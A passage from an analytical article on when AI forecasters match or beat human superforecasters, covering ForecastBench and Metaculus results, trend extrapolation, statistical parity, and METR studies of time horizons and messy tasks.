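| Metaculus, AI passes the Pros | February 2026 | Mid-2027 | A team of bots drew level in spring 2026 |

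If parity on ForecastBench counts, Cowen was right and Silver was wrong by about a decade. Silver may have had a harder test in mind, such as matching forecasters who can update their forecasts or use AI themselves.

The survey answers come from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey. Superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups, but many respondents thought beating the benchmark would mean little. One superforecaster predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". AI had probably reached parity within five months of the survey's publication, but the question was when AI would beat the benchmark, so 2028 could still be right for a clear lead.

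The forecasts from Metaculus (2026) are harder to score. They accompany a leaderboard of models that all use the same standard prompt, while the team that drew level with the Pros consisted of specialised bots with extra research steps. According to Astral Codex Ten, the leaderboard models were still only approaching the community's forecast on Metaculus' chart in May 2026. The tournament that ended in parity ran from 7 January to 15 April, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, so it had been running for almost six weeks when Metaculus published its forecast of mid-2027 on 17 February.

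### How to calculate a crossing date

In January 2026, Bastani and colleagues calculated that the best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and that superforecasters still led by 0.017. A straight line then gives:

years until parity = gap ÷ improvement per year = 0.017 ÷ 0.015 = 1.1

Counting from October 2025, when the best system made its forecasts, puts parity in November 2026. This date is very sensitive to small errors. If the true gap was 0.022, parity would arrive four months later. If improvement slowed to 0.010 a year, it would arrive about seven months later.

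The projected date is when the two scores become equal, but the institute announced parity in July because the test could no longer tell them apart. A noisy test reaches that point sooner. In a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the gap stops being significant once it falls below 1.64 standard errors, so:

head start = 1.64 × standard error ÷ improvement per year

With a standard error of 0.006 and an improvement of 0.015 a year, a system would reach statistical parity about eight months before it caught up. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error and shorten that interval to four months. Cassi's score was close to the superforecasters', since its p-value of 0.41 implies a gap of only about a quarter of a standard error. The gap was about one standard error for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

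Repeated testing can also make the date too early. One respondent in the institute's survey warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If ten AI systems were all truly one standard error worse than the superforecasters, and their errors were independent, each would have a 16 per cent chance of scoring better, and there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one did. Real systems share many errors, which lowers the second figure, but the first system to take the lead is still likely to have had some luck.

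### Why a straight line is a weak guide near a limit

The Metaculus tournaments show that a trend line can be badly wrong. A line through the AI team's four scores from mid-2024 to mid-2025 falls by 3.5 points a quarter and predicts about −30 for spring 2026, but the actual score was −1.25. Metaculus had described the four results as showing "no clear trend".

The ForecastBench line did much better, but it can't continue indefinitely. A Brier score that starts at 0.131 and falls by 0.015 a year reaches zero in less than nine years. Zero would mean knowing every outcome in advance with certainty, so the line has to bend before then. Past scores may not show where. The table compares the line with a curve that levels off at 0.070:

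score = 0.070 + 0.064 × (2/3)^years

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Curve that levels off | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.074 |

For the first three years the two differ by at most about 0.003, too little to detect with a few hundred test questions. Two years later they differ by 0.022, more than the superforecasters' lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025. Someone who expects AI to stop slightly above the human level and someone who expects it to go far beyond can therefore fit the same data equally well.

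The newest Metaculus results also leave it unclear whether AI is still gaining on the Pros. The AI team's score rose by about one point between spring and summer 2026, but Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change, which implies a margin of error of about seven points either way. AI may have stopped gaining, or it may still be gaining several points a season.

A trend can also flatten for reasons other than irreducible error. On ForecastBench's market questions, Bastani and colleagues found that models improved by 0.015 a year when their prompts included the market price and by 0.036 when they did not. The trend was slower with the price mostly because the price already gave weak models a good score, which left later models less to gain.

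Similar problems affect predictions about other kinds of work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the *time horizons* of AI models for METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and an exponential curve fitted the data very well. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so they considered it essentially impossible to predict from the data whether or when progress would level off.

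They also found that an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the first measurement. OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes. The horizon has to double eight times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which would take about 4.8 years at the past rate. If the first measurement was twice too high, the date would be seven months later. If each doubling takes twice as long as expected, the date would be 4.8 years later.

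### Does progress on clean tests carry over to messy work?

Kwa and colleagues mostly used tasks that a computer can score automatically, but real jobs are usually messier. To see how much this mattered, two contractors and a researcher scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, giving one point for each factor present. Several of these factors also separate forecasting from chess, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working, whether it has to seek out information, and whether it lacks a way to check its answer. The other factors include mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources, and opponents who exploit weaknesses.

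AI models did worse on messier tasks. After allowing for a task's length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves.

If that pattern holds, AI will still reach a given standard on messy tasks, but later. At a gain of 40 points in 28 months, one extra point of messiness delays AI by about six months. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different sets of tasks.

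The pattern may not hold for much messier work. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They picked messiness factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the list may fit later models less well. Few short tasks were very messy, which makes it harder to separate the effects of length and messiness.

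Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for an AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files, then gave the files and folders meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely.

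They also tested models on a few real jobs from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes. A contractor needed 93 minutes, and AI models failed in all 30 attempts. They knew the programming tools well but struggled with the wider context of the project. An AI can therefore match a skilled newcomer and still be far behind an experienced employee, even on a seemingly simple job.

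METR ran two further studies in 2025. In the first, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 such tasks. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without further work. Both studies used models from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The results still show that a good score on an automatic test can greatly overstate how useful a system is.

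### From one task to another

The date when AI outperforms people at one task is weak evidence of when it will do so at another. Chess and Go are as similar as any two cases here, yet using chess to predict Go would have given a date wrong by one or two decades. Kwa and colleagues expect time horizons to differ between fields such as law, mathematics and biology. The date also depends on which people the AI has to beat, as the case of the contractors and maintainers shows.

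The reasons for a result are a better guide to other tasks than its date. Exact simulators helped programs at chess, poker and Stratego, so they should help at other tasks that a computer can simulate exactly. People did poorly where they had to combine many facts and rarely learned the outcome. In other work of that kind, such as selecting job applicants, a simple formula may already do better than a professional, and researchers can test this now without more advanced AI.

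Progress in one field has also become better evidence about others, because the same models now work in many fields. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory had no direct bearing on medicine or law. The leading AI forecasters use general language models that also write software and prove theorems, and Hindustan Times attributes much of the forecasters' improvement to companies spending huge sums to scale up those models. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem to produce new insights at the edge of human knowledge. He changed his mind partly because they had started to solve open problems in mathematics.

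Progress doesn't always carry over, even between closely related tasks. The AI systems that did poorly on conditional questions in about 2025 apparently didn't fully understand what they were being asked. A year later, AI matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, but according to Astral Codex Ten, experts still wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person at conditional ones.
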